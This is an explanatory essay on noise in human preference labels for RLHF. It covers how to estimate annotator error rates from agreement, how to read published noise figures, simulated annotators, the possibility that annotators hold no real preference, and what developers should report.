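Simulated robot tasks come with a programmed reward, which looks like a true oracle. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked human labels against that reward on two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on the other. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, so carelessness can't easily explain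 a rate of 60%. Perhaps people judged how controlled the movement looked, or ties counted as contradictions. Policies trained on these labels still scored 70 and 89 on the two tasks, compared with 5 and 14 for the weakest method tested. Pre-training on unlabelled movements may have helped, but the labels probably weren't as bad as the 60% suggests.

### What agreement between two annotators implies

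Most projects can afford to have two people label some of the same pairs. Suppose each annotator is wrong with probability η, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − η)² + η².

Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, η is about 0.16. Their disagreement rate of 27% is much higher than this because a mistake by either one is enough to cause a disagreement. With 1,000 pairs labelled twice, the 95% interval for η runs from about 0.14 to 0.18. (The equation has another solution, 0.84, for annotators who are usually wrong. Agreement alone can't rule it out.)

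A third annotator makes it possible to drop the assumption of equal accuracy. For each two annotators, let c be twice their agreement minus 1. Independence makes c the product of 1 − 2η for one and 1 − 2η for the other, so the first annotator's rate follows from

1 − 2η₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

For example, suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. Their error rates are then 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25.

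The two-annotator formula underestimates annotator error when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose two annotators are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which again gives 73% agreement. But each is wrong on 27% of pairs, while the formula gives 16%. This is the worst case if the annotators' errors on any given pair are independent and neither annotator errs more than half of the time on any pair, so under those conditions η lies between the formula's value and the raw disagreement rate.

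The Bradley-Terry model falls inside this range. In the earlier case where utility differences follow a normal distribution with variance 1, η is 0.325. Two such annotators would agree on about 59% of pairs, and applying the formula to that agreement rate gives an estimate of 0.29 for η.

Shared bias is a bigger problem because it makes annotators agree on wrong labels. Suppose both annotators follow a rule that is wrong on 10% of pairs, and each also slips at random on 16%. They still agree on 73% of pairs, since agreement depends only on the slips. By the earlier formula for a rule with random slips, each annotator's error rate η is about 0.23. If the rule were wrong on 30% of pairs, η would be 0.36 with the same agreement. Without any assumption about dependence, 73% agreement shows only that η averages at least 13.5% across the two annotators, because one must be wrong whenever they disagree.

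### Published noise rates

Papers often report all these comparisons as "noise". *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects rates from earlier work and defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's label. The table below gives some of its figures, which describe annotators and models from 2024 or earlier.

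| Who or what gave the preference | Dataset | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models | TL;DR summaries | 22% |
| Language models | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| Reward models | TL;DR summaries | 21.3–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 26.3% |
| Reward models | WebGPT | 34.8% |

A reader can't use these figures as η without checking what each one was measured against. If a reward model's rate comes from comparing it with human labels, it is m. If the range for people is the disagreement between two annotators, the independence formula converts 19% and 37% into error rates of about 0.11 and 0.25. The abstract's statement that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy needs the same check.

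### When a model flags the errors

A model can check a whole dataset more cheaply than experts can. If it flags every pair it ranks differently from the label, the flagged share is m by definition. This share equals the annotator error rate η only if the number of correct labels the model contradicts equals the number of wrong labels it repeats.

In the earlier fresh-noise example, the model would flag 300 of 1,000 pairs, including 75 with correct labels, and miss 25 pairs with wrong labels. A model that had fully learned the length annotator's rule would flag no pairs.

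Pan and colleagues propose a training method that leaves out suspicious labels. They estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool for finding labels that fit poorly with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
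| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The 125,334 items flagged in HH-RLHF, 38.97% of the total, are single responses, so the percentage does not estimate how often annotators chose the worse response in a pair. HH-RLHF consists of about 161,000 training pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Suppose the two responses in a pair deserve 9 and 8 out of 10, and the annotator correctly rejects the second. A model given only the second response may predict a good label and flag the item, although the comparison was right. This could explain much of the gap between the datasets built from comparisons, HH-RLHF and SHP, and HelpSteer, where people rated responses separately.

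Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went further and replaced the labels they suspected were wrong. Their method directs human labelling to examples that a language model is likely to mislabel, so mistakes in the existing human labels would have made the method look worse in tests. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their experiments.

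Reversing every disagreement replaces the annotators' order with the model's. The new labels therefore have the model's error rate, e, and improve on the annotators' labels only if e is below η. Reversing labels also changes what the paper's accuracy figures mean. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data, but it was measured against labels that a reward model had revised. The paper's "human" baseline also uses the revised labels.

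Xu and colleagues tested this choice. They trained language models with DPO on the original and the revised labels, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the responses with those of the starting model on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Revised | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Sampling error could explain the gain on TL;DR, but not the gain on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. If that is true for HH-RLHF, more than half of the reversed labels were wrong, so η is above 0.125. The test gives no useful upper limit on η, because the reward model doesn't reverse the annotator mistakes it has learned. The test also doesn't show that most of the reversals were correct by human standards, since the reward model and Claude may share preferences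 that most people don't have.

### Simulated annotators

Researchers who build the annotators themselves know η exactly, because they choose the order that counts as true.

Researchers can choose the rate of wrong labels or let it result from the formula that generates them. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the Bradley-Terry formula happened to produce 33.6% wrong labels. Gao and colleagues instead adjusted the formula's temperature to reach target error rates from 5% to 50%. Judging by their settings, a temperature of 1 would have given about 21% wrong labels for summaries and 29% for dialogues.

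Simulations like these can show how a known amount of random error affects training. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 770 million parameters using DPO, with an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gain in true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones.

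Gao and colleagues also compared random flips, Bradley-Terry choices and labels based on scores with normally distributed errors. All three kinds of error did similar harm, so they concluded that the noise rate matters more than the type of noise. But all three were random, and the experiment had no equivalent of the length annotator.

AlpacaFarm came closer to imitating people. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from various language models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random when generating training data. Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, nearly as often as a person did (66%). Random reversals at this rate halve the gap between the agreement rate and 50%, so agreement should fall to about 57.5%.

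Dubois and colleagues say that this lower agreement doesn't make the labels less faithful to human preferences, because the noise is unbiased and both versions represent the same underlying preferences.

High agreement can come from a less realistic annotator. Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency by how often a label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Difference from majority |
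|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random reversals | 43% |

Labels from the GPT-4 prompt matched human labels about as often as the group's did, but they were far too consistent. With human labels or the noisy simulated ones, optimising harder against the reward model eventually made responses worse. This didn't happen with the GPT-4 labels, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that much stronger optimisation was safe.

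The 25% reversal rate is a simulation setting and doesn't estimate how often people make mistakes. If all pairs were equally difficult, a rate of about 12% would have been enough to match the human figure of 35%. The noisy simulated labels were more realistic than the GPT-4 labels but worse for training. Human judges preferred a model trained on the noisy labels to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on the GPT-4 labels and 55% for one trained on human labels.

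Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also reversed 25% of labels, on the grounds that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. This treats disagreement between two people as the error rate of one. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, 25% disagreement implies an η of only about 0.15, and two annotators who are each wrong 25% of the time would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. The setting is still plausible, because they would agree on the other 62.5%, which is within the 60–75% range of human agreement rates the paper cites.

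They used the noisy labels to train groups of five reward models. In best-of-N sampling, choosing responses by the average score still led to over-optimisation, but choosing by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, did not. However, all five models learned from the same labels. If real annotators share a habit, all five may learn it and agree on the wrong response. Randomly reversing labels can't test for this.

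Simulations can't show how often people are wrong, which pairs mislead them or whether they tend to make the same mistakes, because the researcher chooses all of this. The oracle may also contain human biases. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred longer outputs, and Coste and colleagues used a reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences, as their oracle. If that model learned to favour length, a preference for length is treated as correct in the simulation.

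Without an oracle, researchers can still check whether simulated labels are as inconsistent as human ones, or whether methods that work well in simulation also work well with human labels. In AlpacaFarm, the rank correlation between the two settings was 0.98 across eleven models, some of which Dubois and colleagues had not trained. This is good evidence for using the simulator to choose a training method, but it doesn't provide an estimate of η for people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

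### When there may be no true order

An error rate is defined only when there is a correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often give a label without having a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In their notation, an annotator's preference can be 0, 1 or absent. An annotator with no preference still has to choose a response, but that choice can't be an error.

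This gives another explanation for 73% agreement. Suppose the two responses are equally good in 54% of pairs, and annotators choose at random on those and correctly on the rest. They agree on 73% of pairs without making any errors. Their labels look exactly like those of the annotators who guessed on 54% of pairs and had an η of 0.27 because one response in each of those pairs was better.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people rated similar items in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such differences in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

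They then took the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same response to the same prompt, and classified them by content:

- 25 cases (57%) seemed to involve no real preference. One person rated a chatbot's greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- 14 cases (32%) seemed to involve a preference formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
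- 4 cases (9%) looked like confusion or inattention.
- 1 case (2%) looked like a real but unsettled view.

The 57% covers only cases the researchers chose for their inconsistency, so it does not estimate the share of all labels that have no preference behind them. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. Someone who rates a greeting at 10 and then at 100 may not be paying attention, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency also occurs among people who pass attention checks.

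PluriHarms examines seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 people. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of observations on these, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, and 7.9% of observations reversed that order by more than 15 points. This second percentage is the closest the paper comes to an estimate of η, with the researchers as the experts.

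The other figures don't translate into error rates for pairwise labels. A person whose ratings all drop by 20 points on a bad day is inconsistent by this measure but still ranks every pair the same way.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency isn't neutral. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.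 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

Annotators may also disagree because of settled differences in their values, which count as errors only if we assume a single true order. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. If a researcher defines the majority's choice as the true order, η is 0.4 on such pairs even if everyone labels exactly as they intend.

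Asking people the same question twice can help to separate slips from settled differences. Suppose people agree with their own earlier labels on 85% of pairs and with other people's labels on 73%. If slips are independent, equally likely on every pair and occur at rate f, then (1 − 2f)² = 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, so f is about 0.08. For two different people whose settled views differ on a share d of pairs,

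(1 − 2f)² × (1 − 2d) = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46,

which gives d ≈ 0.17. Most of the disagreement in this example comes from views that people would repeat if asked again. The calculation can't show whether those views are values or biases. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistency checks also miss people who understand a word such as "helpful" differently but always apply it in the same way.

### What to report

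A reader needs to know what was compared and which assumptions any correction relies on. The table shows how a developer might report a hypothetical test in which a reward model's measured accuracy is 70%.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Parties compared | Reward model and annotator for accuracy; two annotators for η |
| Reference | One label per pair from a single annotator, not the true order |
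| How we obtained the error rate | Two people labelled 500 separate pairs and agreed on 73%, which gives η = 0.16 |
| Assumptions about dependence | Annotators err independently of each other and of the model, at the same rate on every pair |
| Raw accuracy | 70% on 1,000 held-out pairs |
| Corrected accuracy | 79.5%, with a 95% interval of about 75–84% |

The interval covers only sampling error, so the developer should also show how much the result depends on the assumptions. If η is 0.16 but the model's errors may depend on the annotators' errors, the general bounds put the model's agreement with the true order between 54% and 86%. If some pairs may also be harder than others, η could be as high as 0.27, which widens the range to 43–97%. Shared bias among the annotators could widen it further. Expert labels on a few hundred of the test pairs would narrow these ranges more than another thousand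 labels from the same annotators. A developer with neither expert nor repeated labels should report the 70% as agreement with annotators and leave it uncorrected.
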